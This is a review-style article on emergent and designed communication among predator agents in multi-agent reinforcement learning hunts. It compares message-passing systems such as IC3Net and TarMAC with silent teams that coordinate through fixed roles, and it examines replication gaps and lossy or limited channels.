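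Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the basic forms of CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC, agents with the same observations and equivalent positions in the communication network must compute the same output. Two such predators cannot agree that one will go left and the other right, however much they communicate, though they may still separate by chance if they pick their moves at random. Giving each agent an identity number or random input solves this. It improved performance on tasks that required agents to break such ties, but could slow learning on others. Ties should be rare in IC3Net's hunt because each predator knows its own square.

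### A gate that compares beliefs

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, kept most of IC3Net but replaced its learned gate with a fixed rule, under which an agent sends a message only to teammates whose beliefs differ enough from its own. A small extra layer turns each agent's hidden state into a belief *b*, a set of eight probabilities that add up to one. The eight categories have no preset meaning. Agent *i* sends to agent *j* if

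D(*b*ᵢ ‖ *b*ⱼ) = Σ *b*ᵢ(*n*) log(*b*ᵢ(*n*) / *b*ⱼ(*n*)) > ε,

where the sum runs over the eight categories, the beliefs come from the previous step and ε is a threshold. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

The divergence depends on which agent comes first. Suppose a predator that has seen something assigns a probability of 55% to one of eight categories and spreads the rest evenly, while its teammate assigns one eighth to each. The divergence is about 0.52 from the first predator to the second and 0.40 in the other direction. With ε at 0.5, only the better-informed predator sends its message, which seems right.

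Kaman's account of the first step contradicts this rule. Every agent starts with one eighth in each category, and Kaman writes that all agents communicate at first because identical distributions have zero divergence. But zero does not exceed any threshold tested, so every gate should be closed. Kaman also writes that the gate starts to block messages as beliefs diverge, but the formula would open it. Elsewhere, the paper explains that a low threshold makes the gate fire almost constantly, which fits the formula, so the error is probably in the wording and not in the program. One step without messages out of 80 would make little difference anyway.

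Two other problems are more serious. To apply the rule, agent *i* needs agent *j*'s belief from the previous step, but it has no obvious way to get it if *j* was silent. It is also unclear how the beliefs could improve with training. Kaman says that the belief layer learns through the policy, but in the equations the layer's output affects only the gate, and the gate passes no error signal back. Unless the program contains a connection that the equations omit, the layer would keep its random starting weights.

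On the 20×20 grid, a threshold of ε = 0.5 gave an average of 73.8 steps, against 75.3 for Kaman's own runs of IC3Net. All the predators reached the prey in 42% of hunts, compared with 31% for IC3Net. If failed hunts count as 80 steps, successful hunts took about 65 steps with either gate, so the new gate made success more common but not faster. On the 10×10 grid, no threshold beat IC3Net. The improvement on the larger grid is modest, especially since ε = 0.5 was the best of four thresholds.

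### What happened when others ran IC3Net

The more important result is that IC3Net itself did badly. Kaman could not reproduce the 52.4 steps that Singh and colleagues reported, and blames tuning that the original paper did not describe. *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similarly poor figure on a grid of the same size with the same number of predators. The table gives average steps.

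| Grid and team | Original figure | Kaman | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, silent, shared reward in the original | 28.0 | 40.0 | – |
| 10×10, CommNet | 13.1 | 37.2 | – |
| 10×10, IC3Net | 13.0 | 27.2 | – |
| 20×20, silent, shared reward in the original | 77.4 | 80.0 | – |
| 20×20, CommNet | 76.5 | 80.0 | – |
| 20×20, IC3Net | 52.4 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| 20×20, TarMAC with a gate | 41.7 | – | 60.7 |

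Tuning may well be part of the explanation. Singh and colleagues say they tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network, while Kaman used a single value. But Kaman's silent predators also did much worse than Singh's on the 10×10 grid. Neither messages nor a gate can account for that, so something more general about the training or the rules must have differed.

The original paper describes its setup inconsistently. Its results list 3, 5 and 10 predators for the three grids, but its task description gives 5, 10 and 20. The text also says that a predator on the prey receives a reward of 0.05 per step in the mixed setting, while the accompanying formula sets this reward to zero. This difference could change what the predators learn. A hunt ends when the last predator reaches the prey, so a predator already there would lose reward by calling its teammates over if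 it received 0.05 per step, but not if it received nothing.

Luo and colleagues gave no reward for waiting and used a hidden state half the size of the original, so their experiment isn't an exact replication either. They also tested a hand-written strategy in which predators sweep the grid row by row and the first to see the prey sends its location to the rest. It took 68.9 steps on the 20×20 grid, fewer than IC3Net. On a 12×12 grid, they trained teams of five and then changed the number of predators. IC3Net slowed from 29.3 steps with two predators to 35.7 with fifteen, which is consistent with extra messages diluting the useful ones. The hand-written strategy sped up from 33.4 steps to 15.6.

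Attention still beat averaging when Luo and colleagues ran both, but they found an error in TarMAC's code that can let messages through even when every agent closes its gate. Their own network, which combines attention with a working gate, took 71.8 steps, close to IC3Net's 73.8. Some of TarMAC's advantage may therefore come from messages that its gate should have blocked. When they also trained their network to reconstruct the true map from each agent's hidden state, it needed only 56.5 steps, so the network can evidently learn much more than it did from the reward alone.

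There is some evidence on the other side. Das and colleagues report that they kept IC3Net's training details, and their version with attention was even faster than the original. Members of both teams worked at Facebook AI Research, so Das and colleagues may have had settings that outsiders lacked.

The 52.4 steps may accurately record what Singh and colleagues' program did, but they are a poor guide to how much messages usually help on a large grid. In Kaman's runs, IC3Net beat the silent team there by about 5 steps, compared with more than 20 in the original. Kaman's runs support the direction of the result better than its size. The IC3Net teams brought every predator to the prey in 31% of hunts on the large grid and 89% on the smaller one, while the silent teams never did so on either. Even this comparison may mix the effects of messages and rewards, because Singh and colleagues' silent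 controller of the same name learned from a shared reward. Kaman did not report a silent team with individual rewards, the comparison that made the original result convincing.

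## The view that coordination needs no messages: fixed roles and reading the prey

In Yong and Miikkulainen's version of the hunt, silent predators did better than predators that told each other where they were, unlike most of the silent teams described so far. The silent predators learned to catch the prey in fewer than half as many generations and coped better when the prey behaved in unfamiliar ways. Yong and Miikkulainen conclude that some tasks need only role-based cooperation, in which each predator plays a fixed role and the predators coordinate by responding to the prey's movements.

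### Three ways to control the same team

The three predators start side by side in a corner of the wrap-around grid, and the prey starts at a random position. The prey is as fast as the predators, so they have to trap it between them. Yong and Miikkulainen compared three ways of using neural networks to choose the predators' moves.

| Arrangement | What a network receives | Weights per network | Generations needed |
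|---|---|---|---|
| Silent: one network per predator | The prey's relative position | 21 | Fewest |
| Communicating: one network per predator | The relative positions of the prey and both teammates | 88 | More than twice as many as silent teams |
| Central controller: one network for the team | The prey's position relative to all three predators | 189 | About 50% more than communicating teams |

In the communicating team, each predator constantly broadcasts its position. Yong and Miikkulainen compare this to a hunt in the dark, where the predators can hear the prey but must call out to reveal their own positions.

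The method evolves single neurons instead of whole networks. Each internal neuron of each network has its own population of 100 candidates. In every generation, the program draws neurons at random from these populations to build 1,000 teams, runs nine hunts with each team, and credits the team's average score to every neuron in it. A neuron therefore scores well only if it works well with the rest of its own network and with the other two predators. The three predators never exchange genes, so they can become quite different.

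The prey stood still at first and became faster and more evasive over six stages. Predators that faced the full-speed prey from the start failed because they rarely got close enough to learn how to catch it. A team counted as solving the task when it caught the prey from nine standard starting positions.

All three arrangements could reach this standard, so the comparison shows how quickly evolution found a solution, not which team hunted best in the end. The number of weights alone doesn't explain why the central controller was slow, since the three communicating networks had 264 in total.

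### How the prey's flight coordinates the hunt

A silent predator has no memory and cannot sense its teammates, so its move depends only on the prey's position relative to its own. In a typical hunt that Yong and Miikkulainen describe, predators 2 and 3 move east until the prey is directly north of them, then chase it north. Predator 1 moves west until it is in the same column as the prey, then moves only sideways to stay in that column.

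Predators 2 and 3 first head east and the prey runs east ahead of them, while predator 1 goes the other way around the grid. When the predators have closed in to its south, the prey turns north. It is now directly above predators 2 and 3, so they start chasing it. Predator 1 lines up with the prey and acts as a blocker. Because the grid wraps around, a prey that keeps running north eventually reaches the blocker, and the chasers close in from behind.

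This is stigmergy, because each predator responds to a change in the prey's path that its teammates helped cause. Predators 2 and 3 only have to chase the prey north and need no information about the blocker, because that teammate has already evolved to be in the prey's way. The strategy works wherever the prey starts, even if the predators start chasing at different times.

The communicating teams behaved in more varied ways. One team sometimes chased the prey vertically and sometimes horizontally, and its predators switched roles depending on where the others were. Yong and Miikkulainen compare the silent predators to a well-trained soccer team, whose players know what to expect from each other, and the communicating predators to a pickup team, whose players have to keep watching each other.

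Researchers have done little with stigmergy in learning agents since then. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) calls it under-explored and describes a framework that links agents through a digital pheromone map. Such a map is arguably closer to Jim and Giles's message board than to a fleeing prey, because designers add it so that agents can pass information through it.

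### Why knowing more slowed the predators down

The communicating networks were larger, which alone might have slowed evolution. To check this, Yong and Miikkulainen gave all three arrangements networks of the same size and fed random noise into the inputs that an arrangement did not use. The number of generations needed to learn barely changed, and the silent predators still learned fastest, so the networks evolved to ignore the noise with little difficulty.

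Teammates' positions were harder to ignore. To measure how much predators relied on them, Yong and Miikkulainen kept the prey in one place, moved the teammates around and counted how often a predator's choice of move changed. In communicating teams, 91% of actions depended on the teammates' positions. These predators could have evolved to disregard the broadcasts and play fixed roles, but that would have required switching off many connections at once, so a workable strategy that used the broadcasts was easier to evolve.

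Yong and Miikkulainen then started some communicating teams with the weights on the broadcasts set to zero, so the predators initially ignored the broadcasts. These teams evolved about three times faster than ordinary communicating teams, and about as fast as silent ones. Only 14% of their actions came to depend on teammates, and they mostly played fixed roles. When every weight started at zero, 48% of actions came to depend on teammates, and the teams did not evolve significantly faster.

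Evolution slowed because the predators reacted randomly to the broadcasts from the start and evolution then built on those reactions, not merely because a channel was present. Jim and Giles's teams likewise evolved faster when they first learned to hunt with shorter strings. Both results suggest that agents may learn better if they can hunt before they start responding to messages.

### Where fixed roles hold and where they fail

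Fixed roles can still work when the prey does something new. Yong and Miikkulainen tested trained teams on a prey that moved three squares at a time and made random moves, either 20% or 50% of the time. The silent teams caught it in about half of the hunts in both tests, significantly more often than the communicating teams, whose predators tended to change roles at the wrong moments.

Neither kind of team could cope with a prey that always ran to the right. Because this prey did not react to the predators, a silent predator could not infer anything about its teammates from the prey's movements. The communicating predators still had the broadcasts, but they had not evolved against this kind of prey.

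The predators also have to be different from one another. When Yong and Miikkulainen used three copies of one communicating network, only 3 of 100 evolutionary runs produced a team that solved the task. The copies start close together, so they behave alike and have no easy way to decide which should be the blocker. Evolving three predators separately did not work either. Each learned to chase the prey as well as a lone predator could, but together they followed it around the grid as a pack.

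The silent team therefore still has to settle on roles, but it does so before the hunt, over many generations of evolution in which the same three populations are tested together. A predator joining unfamiliar teammates would not have this advantage and might need some way to find out which role was free.

A prey that learns is a harder test. Rajagopalan (2016), in *The Evolution of Coordinated Cooperative Behaviors*, let the prey evolve against three silent predators that could sense only the prey. The prey learned to exploit fixed roles. At first it ran in small circles with one predator behind it while the other two stayed in their blocking positions. Later it waited for two attackers to converge and then dodged the stationary blocker. The predators evolved to switch between attacking and blocking during a hunt. Silent predators can therefore be more flexible than the chasers and blocker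 above, at least when the prey forces them to be.

Rajagopalan also tested teams that hunted four prey at once, each as fast as the predators and each fleeing from the nearest predator. Silent predators with a shared reward evolved systematic cooperation, but predators that also sensed each other's positions did best. Rajagopalan writes that this "directly contradicts" the earlier finding, and attributes the difference to the number of prey. A change of direction is easy to interpret when every predator is chasing the same animal, but with four prey a predator cannot easily tell which one its teammates are after.

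The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Rajagopalan's predators used a more elaborate controller, with a separate network to track each prey, and this may have made it easier to use extra information. Rajagopalan also measured how many prey the teams caught, while Yong and Miikkulainen counted the generations needed to solve the task.

Shared positions were not always enough to produce cooperation. In another test, the predators could hunt slow prey alone for 100 points each, or hunt one fast prey together. They ignored the fast prey and hunted alone when it was worth 150 points to each predator, but cooperated when it was worth 450.

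### Whether broadcasting positions is a fair test

The obvious objection to Yong and Miikkulainen's experiment is that their predators did not invent a code, as Jim and Giles's did. The researchers decided what every message contained, so a predator could not withhold its position, send something else or announce what it was about to do. This is not emergent communication in the sense used here, and the experiment compares predators that know where their teammates are with predators that don't.

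Yong and Miikkulainen reply that positions are useful information, and that robots often have to send them by radio because they cannot see each other. They accept that richer messages are possible, and suggest that identical predators might do better if each chose a role, such as chasing north or blocking, and announced it to the others.

The objection is a serious challenge to the claim that communication slows learning. Predators that learned what to send could leave out information their teammates did not need, so an invented code might not slow learning in the same way. But the objection does little to weaken the claim that this hunt needs no communication, because the silent predators caught the prey from all nine test positions. Even a perfect code could not have raised that success rate, though it might have led to faster captures, which the scoring did not reward.

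Yong and Miikkulainen still expect predators to need communication when they must occupy exact positions at the same moment, as in the surround versions of the task. They also think coordination without messages could be insufficient when obstacles are irregular, because a predator that cannot carry out its role has no way to tell the others.

### Predators that watch each other

Most silent predators in later research can see their teammates, so they can respond to each other directly as well as through the prey. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) studies how much this implicit signaling helps. It defines implicit signals as ones the sender need not intend as communication.

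The work grew out of Grupen and colleagues' earlier spectrum of communication in nature, which runs from signals that carry little information, such as pheromone trails, to human language. Where a species falls on the spectrum depends on what its body can do and how hard survival is for it. Grupen and colleagues argue that researchers who want agents to develop language-like codes should first understand how simpler forms arise.

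In the 2022 experiment, three pursuers chase one evader in a continuous space that wraps around. The evader is harder to trap than Yong and Miikkulainen's prey because it takes all the pursuers into account. It chooses the heading θ that gives the lowest value of

U(θ) = Σ cos(θ − θᵢ) / rᵢ,

where θᵢ is the direction of pursuer *i*, rᵢ is its distance, and the sum runs over all three pursuers. If they are equally far away to the east, north and west, the east and west terms cancel and the evader runs due south, through the gap. If they are equally far away and evenly spaced around it, all the terms cancel, and no direction is better than any other.

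Pursuers receive 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 points for each step without one. Untrained pursuers that are slower than the evader almost never catch it, so they have almost no successes to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that become harder. The pursuers began at 1.2 times the evader's speed and slowed in steps to 0.4 times. Early in training, they also ran straight at the evader, which works while they are faster and provides examples of success. Teams trained without either part of this curriculum failed to learn.

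The trained pursuers could still catch the evader at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared them with three other teams:

- Greedy pursuers, which run straight at the evader and ignore each other, began to fail once they were no faster than the evader.
- Pursuers trained with the same curriculum but unable to see their teammates failed at 80% of the evader's speed and below.
- Pursuers following a hand-written pincer strategy, which uses teammates' positions to encircle the evader, also failed at 80% and below.

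The pursuers that could not see each other developed fixed roles, and each nearly always caught the evader from the same angle. Grupen and colleagues call this over-commitment. Pursuers that could see each other also had preferred angles, but they adjusted them during the chase and sometimes backed away to keep the formation.

In Grupen and colleagues' task, fixed roles worked as long as the pursuers were at least as fast as the evader, as they were in Yong and Miikkulainen's training. Knowing where teammates were became important when the pursuers were slower. The two studies therefore don't seem to conflict, even though Yong and Miikkulainen's predators learned more slowly when they knew their teammates' positions.

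The prey's behaviour probably matters as much as its speed. Yong and Miikkulainen's silent teams caught a prey three times as fast as themselves about half the time. Apart from its random moves, however, that prey fled only from the nearest predator, so it could run towards a blocker farther away. A prey that looks for gaps between predators is less likely to do this.

The pincer team shows that seeing teammates is not enough by itself. Grupen and colleagues first presented this strategy as lacking the "interaction rules" by which animals adjust to each other. In the later paper, they class it as capable of implicit signalling, since each pursuer takes its teammates' positions into account. On that reading, two teams had the same kind of information, but only the one that had learned to use it could catch a much faster evader.

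Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, found that chasers and blockers can also emerge when every agent learns separately. One, two or three predators hunted a prey that was also learning, in an open square area. Any agent that left the area lost the hunt for its side. The predators had no message channel but could observe each other's positions and velocities. Predators that could accelerate as quickly as the prey caught it almost every time, even alone. At 80% of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded. Teams succeeded more often, and in most cases far more often than they would have if each member had hunted independently.

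Two slower predators divided roles only when they shared the reward. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each agent spent its time and compared the predators' maps with the prey's. When only the predator that caught the prey earned the reward, both predators' maps closely matched the prey's, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78, as one would expect if both were chasing it. When both predators earned the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator chased the prey while the other stayed in one area and blocked its escape.

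Ten people then controlled the prey with a joystick, which put the predators in situations unlike those in training. Larger teams still caught the prey more often and more quickly. Tsutsui and colleagues also produced similar hunting with simple hand-written rules based on distances. Division of labour in a hunt evidently does not require a message channel or elaborate reasoning about what teammates are thinking. All of these predators could see each other, though, so it may still require information about where teammates are.

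### Coordination or a shared reaction to the prey

A team that closes in from several sides looks coordinated, but its members may simply be reacting to the same prey. Grupen and colleagues tried to measure coordination by asking how much one pursuer's move reveals about a teammate's next move. If *a* is the first pursuer's move and *b* is the teammate's move one step later, this quantity, called mutual information, is

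I = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of moves. It is zero if the moves are independent, and one bit is as much information as the result of a fair coin toss. The pursuers that learned to watch each other reached 0.375 bits per step on average, while no other team exceeded 0.15. Their score rose as they became slower relative to the evader, which suggests that they relied on each other more as the hunt became harder.

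But the score of the greedy pursuers also rose slightly at low speeds, although they ignore their teammates. In one hunt, they happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. The evader zigzagged between them, and because all three reacted to it, their moves became related. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". The measure cannot distinguish it from stigmergy or from direct responses to teammates, so some of the 0.375 bits may come from a shared reaction to the evader. The pursuers that could not see each other failed, which is better evidence that implicit signals mattered.

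In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) built agents that base their decisions on estimates of features people can understand, such as a teammate's orientation, and then altered those estimates. The resulting loss of performance distinguished agents that coordinated from agents that acted independently. The coordinating agents relied heavily on their teammate's orientation, an implicit signal.

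Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, give a reason to be cautious about teams that appear to cooperate without messages. Two predators hunted two prey on small grids, and each always knew where all the others were. In 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina on a five-by-five grid, both trained predators were close to the prey at capture more often than random predators were. But in 21 of the 24, they were on opposite sides of the prey less often than random predators, and the pair gained from hunting together in only two. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would behave much the same way.

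Atif and colleagues expected slower predators to coordinate more, as in Tsutsui and colleagues' experiment, but found the opposite. One possible reason is that each independent learner earned a reward only for its own captures. This cannot be the whole explanation, because predators that learned from the team's combined reward coordinated no better.

A better strategy was available in at least one case. On the smaller grid, when the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited, predators that each chose their own move took 40.8 steps to make two captures. The same kind of predators took 23.7 steps when Atif and colleagues had them follow the best pair of moves in a shared table, and they were more often on opposite sides of the prey. The shared table amounts to central control, and it gave no advantage on an eight-by-eight grid, where the predators had seldom tried the moves it rated best.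 But the result on the smaller grid shows that predators that could see everything still lost time because they did not choose their moves together.

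## When a message channel helps the hunt

Jim and Giles's predators needed messages to catch their prey reliably, while Yong and Miikkulainen's silent predators learned faster than predators that broadcast their positions. If shared signals produce the collective strategy, a message channel should help whenever the hunt requires teamwork. It should add little if predators can coordinate through their roles and the prey's movements alone.

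Both results can be right, because the two hunts differed in what the predators could sense, how many it took to make a capture, whether they could play different roles, and what messages they sent. A small calculation shows how much such differences can change the value of a message.

### What one bit is worth

Suppose two predators hunt a prey that is equally likely to be in the north or the south. If both strike where the prey is, the team earns 10 points. If only one does, the attempt fails and the team gets a negative score, *p*. If both wait, the team earns nothing.

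When both predators see the prey, they strike together and earn 10 points, so a message adds nothing. Now suppose that only predator A sees it. Without a message, predator B can guess, which earns the team (10 + *p*)/2 on average, or both can hold off and earn nothing. A single bit that tells B "north" or "south" lets them earn 10 points every time. The bit is therefore worth

*V* = 10 − max(0, (10 + *p*)/2).

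At *p* = −2, guessing earns 4 points on average, so the bit is worth 6. At *p* = −12, guessing would lose a point on average, so a silent pair does best to give up the hunt, and the bit is worth the full 10.

If neither predator has seen the prey, they have nothing useful to tell each other. The best they can do is follow a plan fixed in advance, such as always trying the north together.

B may also have a better idea of where to go than a coin toss would give. If it picks the correct place with probability *q*, the bit is worth

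*V* = 10 − max(0, 10*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 0.9, this comes to only 1.2 points at *p* = −2 and 2.2 points at *p* = −12. Fixed roles can raise *q*, because a predator that has always hunted with the same teammates knows roughly what they will do. Implicit signals can also raise *q*. If B can see A set off north, a message saves B a step or two at most.

Messages could add little to Yong and Miikkulainen's hunt, because any one predator could capture the prey and each had evolved a role alongside the same two teammates. They could add more in Jim and Giles's hunt, where the predators had to fill four different squares around the prey but all followed the same policy, so none had its own side to take. Jim and Giles's message strings had also evolved to suit the hunt, while Yong and Miikkulainen's predators could send only their positions.

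The formula does not explain why the broadcasts slowed learning, since *V* is never negative. It applies to a pair that already hunts as well as possible and can therefore ignore a useless message. Predators that are still learning need time to discover that the message is useless.

### Sharing sightings and sharing experience

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared hunters that learned independently with hunters that shared what they currently sensed, records of their past hunts, or the policies they had learned. Information about what another hunter sensed helped only if the learner could use it efficiently. Sharing past hunts or policies made learning faster but required more communication. In tasks that required joint action, partners could do much better than independent hunters, although they sometimes learned slowly at first.

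Yong and Miikkulainen's result is about how quickly teams learned, not how well they hunted in the end, so it is consistent with both that slow start and Tan's finding that partners can end up ahead.

Only shared sensations work like the bit in the example, because they give a teammate information about the current hunt. Past hunts and policies contain lessons about how to hunt in general. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) compared these two kinds of sharing in the same task. Two hunters with a limited view had to get close to a randomly moving prey at the same time, within 100 steps. The experiment had four versions, each run ten times: no sharing, shared observations, shared policy parameters (the numbers that define each hunter's neural network), and both together.

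Hunters that shared observations generally earned more because one sighting was enough for both. Even well-trained hunters could fail when each had to find the prey for itself. This resembles the example's case where only A sees the prey, and the result matches the formula's prediction.

Sharing policy parameters also raised the typical reward and made results more consistent from run to run. Each hunter averaged its own parameters with those it received, so an improvement that one hunter found spread to the other. This is a form of joint training that gives no information about where the prey is, and a team could in principle stop sharing once training ended.

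Averaging also makes the two hunters alike, which would have been a serious handicap in Yong and Miikkulainen's hunt, where identical predators almost always failed. Being alike wasn't a problem for Maisonhaute and colleagues' hunters because both had the same task of getting close to a prey that wasn't trying to escape.

In both studies the researchers chose what the hunters would share, so the results concern the value of information and not emergent communication. A team that must invent its own code can gain at most the benefit of having that information, and will gain less if it learns the code badly.

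### Why a small rise in the penalty can matter

In the example, a harsher penalty makes one bit of communication more valuable. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* varied the penalty for a lone attempt. Teams without communication coped with a penalty of 0.50 per predator (2 points for the team) but failed at 0.75 (3 points) and 1.0 (4 points).

The formula predicts this kind of change, but a gradual one, whereas the change in the experiment was abrupt. The table rescales the rewards so that a joint capture is worth 10 points, as in the example, instead of 20. It also shows how likely a partner must be to join in for an attempt to be worthwhile on average. For a team penalty of *c* points, this probability is *c*/(20 + *c*).

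| Team's penalty for a lone attempt | Value of one bit (capture = 10) | Chance of a partner needed | Silent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5.5 | 9% | Managed |
| 3 points | 5.75 | 13% | Failed |
| 4 points | 6.0 | 17% | Failed |

The value of a bit rises by less than 5% between the first two rows, far too little to explain why silent teams went from managing to failing. The required chance of having a partner rises by nearly half. Predators seldom reach a prey together early in training, so an increase of this size may be enough for them to learn to avoid prey. The hunters in *Deep Coordination Graphs* stopped attacking for the same reason.

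If this is the explanation, messages helped mainly by getting the predators through the early part of training. One could test this by training a silent team at the 2-point penalty and then raising the penalty. If the team kept catching prey, a silent strategy existed at the higher penalty and the predators trained without messages had failed to find it. The paper does not report such a test. Agents with messages also stayed close together, which would make joint captures more common, but the paper's example of agents staying close is a battle in *StarCraft*, not the hunt.

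Having a channel was not enough either, since TarMAC and MASIA, which both use messages, earned positive rewards only at the lowest penalty. CommNet and the paper's own system, MARC, succeeded at all three penalty levels. MARC trains its messages partly by how well they help predict an agent's next observation, so its agents can learn to send something informative before they have caught much prey. This training may have helped, but it can't have been essential, since CommNet succeeded without it.

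### When every predator sees the prey

A message can still be useful when every predator can see the prey. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), seven predators chased three faster prey. Each predator saw all three prey but only its three nearest teammates. The team lost more points the farther each prey was from its closest predator, and it also lost points when predators collided. It therefore did badly if all the predators chased the same prey.

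Each predator lacked information about its more distant teammates and about which prey each teammate was chasing. Rajagopalan's predators had a similar problem when there were four prey, and they also did better when they had more information about each other.

Ding and colleagues' system, I2C, lets a predator choose whom to ask. During training, a central critic estimates the value of every combination of moves. From these estimates, I2C works out how predator *i* would choose if it knew all its teammates' moves, and how it would choose if it knew all of them except predator *j*'s. The influence of *j* on *i* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

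*I* = D(P(*a*ᵢ | all teammates' moves) ‖ P(*a*ᵢ | all teammates' moves except *j*'s)).

If *I* exceeds a threshold, the system labels *j* as a teammate that *i* should contact. A small network then learns to predict this label from *i*'s observation, so the predators don't need the critic during the hunt. When the network selects a teammate, *i* sends a request and receives an encoded version of that teammate's observation.

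In 100 test hunts, I2C predators scored an average of −0.83 per step, where values nearer zero are better. Predators that always asked every teammate in view scored −0.88, and silent predators scored −0.98. Most of the gain over silence therefore came from having messages at all, and the rest from choosing whom to ask. The silent team also lacked a training term that I2C uses, but in a separate navigation task, removing this term lowered I2C's score only from −0.73 to −0.77.

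The choice of teammate can also matter more than the number of messages. In the navigation task, agents that chose teammates at random, but asked about as often as I2C's agents, scored −1.30, no better than the −1.26 of silent agents.

TarMAC and IC3Net did worse in the hunt than agents that did not communicate, scoring −1.36 and −1.66. This is weak evidence that messages did harm, because the two systems also differ from the non-communicating agents in how they learn. Ding and colleagues suggest that TarMAC and IC3Net struggle when a team's reward cannot be split into individual rewards.

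Ding and colleagues also had to take information away from agents before they could study the effect of messages. In their traffic task, cars that could see one square around them had enough time to brake, and messages made no real difference. After the researchers removed the cars' sight, silent cars avoided collisions in 48% of runs in the harder version, while cars that used TarMAC, with I2C deciding when to communicate, avoided them in 92%. A large benefit in a benchmark like this partly reflects how much information its designers withheld from the agents.

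### Sending fewer messages

Messages take up radio time and power, so researchers also look for ways to send fewer of them. I2C's predators contacted about 48% of the teammates they could see. Each predator could see at most three of its six teammates, so it contacted at most about 1.4 of them per step on average. Comparing the 48% figure directly with a system that broadcasts to the whole team would be misleading.

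How much the agents needed to communicate also depended on the task. In navigation, I2C agents contacted more than 80% of visible teammates early on, while they were deciding who would go where, but only about 10% by the end. In the predator-prey task, predators near a prey had to keep communicating because the prey kept moving.

Predators can send fewer messages without losing information. In the two-predator example, A could send a message when the prey is in the north and stay silent when it is in the south. As long as B knows that A has seen the prey, B learns as much from silence as from a message, and A sends half as many messages.

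This remains true when the channel loses messages. If one message in five is lost, B goes to the wrong place in 10% of hunts under either code. With the economical code, B errs when the prey is in the north and the message is lost. With a separate message for each place, B errs when either message is lost and it guesses wrongly. In a real search, however, silence may also mean that a teammate has found nothing, and B would have to tell these cases apart.

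In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) studied predators that search for a stationary prey and share a simulated radio channel. Messages can interfere with each other, fade with distance or fail to get past obstacles, and any that get through arrive one step late. There is no direct penalty for sending, but predators have a reason to hold back because staying quiet leaves the channel clearer for their teammates.

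With three predators on a 10×10 grid, the CLOVER system learned to send messages about 65% of the time and performed about as well as a team that sent at every step. With a lower-capacity channel, CLOVER's predators sent less and learned only slightly more slowly, while the team that always sent performed worse.

### Lost and shortened messages

On the same grid with four predators, the channel could help or hurt. Silent predators needed 25.0 steps to reach the prey, CLOVER's predators needed 19.7, and predators using a version of TarMAC needed 43.0. The silent and TarMAC teams learned by the same basic method, so TarMAC's failure is better evidence that a channel can do harm than the failure in Ding and colleagues' hunt. Hu and Krishnamachari think the channel's randomness made learning harder.

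CLOVER has another advantage besides its messages. During training, it takes into account which messages arrived when it works out how much each predator contributed. Without this feature, its predators took 21.4 steps, so the rest of the system, including the messages, still saved about 3.6 of the 5.3 steps that the full system saved over silence.

How a receiver combines its messages also made a difference. In earlier experiments with the same radio model, predators took 21.2 steps when they averaged the messages and 18.7 when they processed each one separately and added the results. An average doesn't show how many messages arrived, and that number varies from step to step when some are lost.

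Teams that train with a perfect channel may be unprepared for one that loses messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* tested this in simple tag, using a channel where message loss depends on the distance between predators. The table shows average rewards as the channel becomes less reliable.

| Team | No loss | Light loss | Medium loss | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
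| Trained on perfect messages | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| Trained with 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| The paper's full method | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 71.2 |

The team trained on perfect messages had clearly come to depend on them. Dropping some messages during training almost eliminated that dependence, with little loss of performance when the channel worked.

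But the results do not show that messages were useful. The two teams that trained with message loss did equally well whether or not their messages arrived, so they may have learned to hunt largely without them. This would be unsurprising, since the predators can see everything except each other's intentions. The full method rewards predators for acting on messages that arrive and disregarding those that do not, which may have improved their hunting in some other way.

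The last row is harder to explain because the channel should not affect a team without messages, yet that team's score rises from 5.2 to 71.2 as the channel gets worse. Something other than the loss of messages must have changed, so any comparison with this team is unreliable. For most of these teams, the standard deviation is also nearly as large as the average score.

A channel can also be too narrow to carry long messages. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments exaggerated this problem. In systems such as CommNet and IC3Net, an agent sends the same list of numbers it uses to choose its own move, so shortening the message also leaves the agent less room to process what it sees. A drop in performance may then have little to do with the channel.

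Their system, SLIM, produces messages separately from the numbers that guide the agent's own choices. To compare systems fairly, they gave each agent a budget β and required that

σ × *k* × *d* ≤ β,

where σ is the share of the team that receives a message, *k* is the number of rounds of messages per step, and *d* is the number of values in each message. With a budget of 64, SLIM's predators found a stationary prey in 12.6 steps on the harder of two settings. CommNet's took 24.8, IC3Net's 20.1 and TarMAC's 17.9. As the researchers reduced the budget to a single number, SLIM lost little of its performance, while the older systems generally got worse.

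One standard 32-bit floating-point number per message is more than enough for a search on a 10×10 grid if the agents learn to use it well, because naming one square takes less than seven bits.

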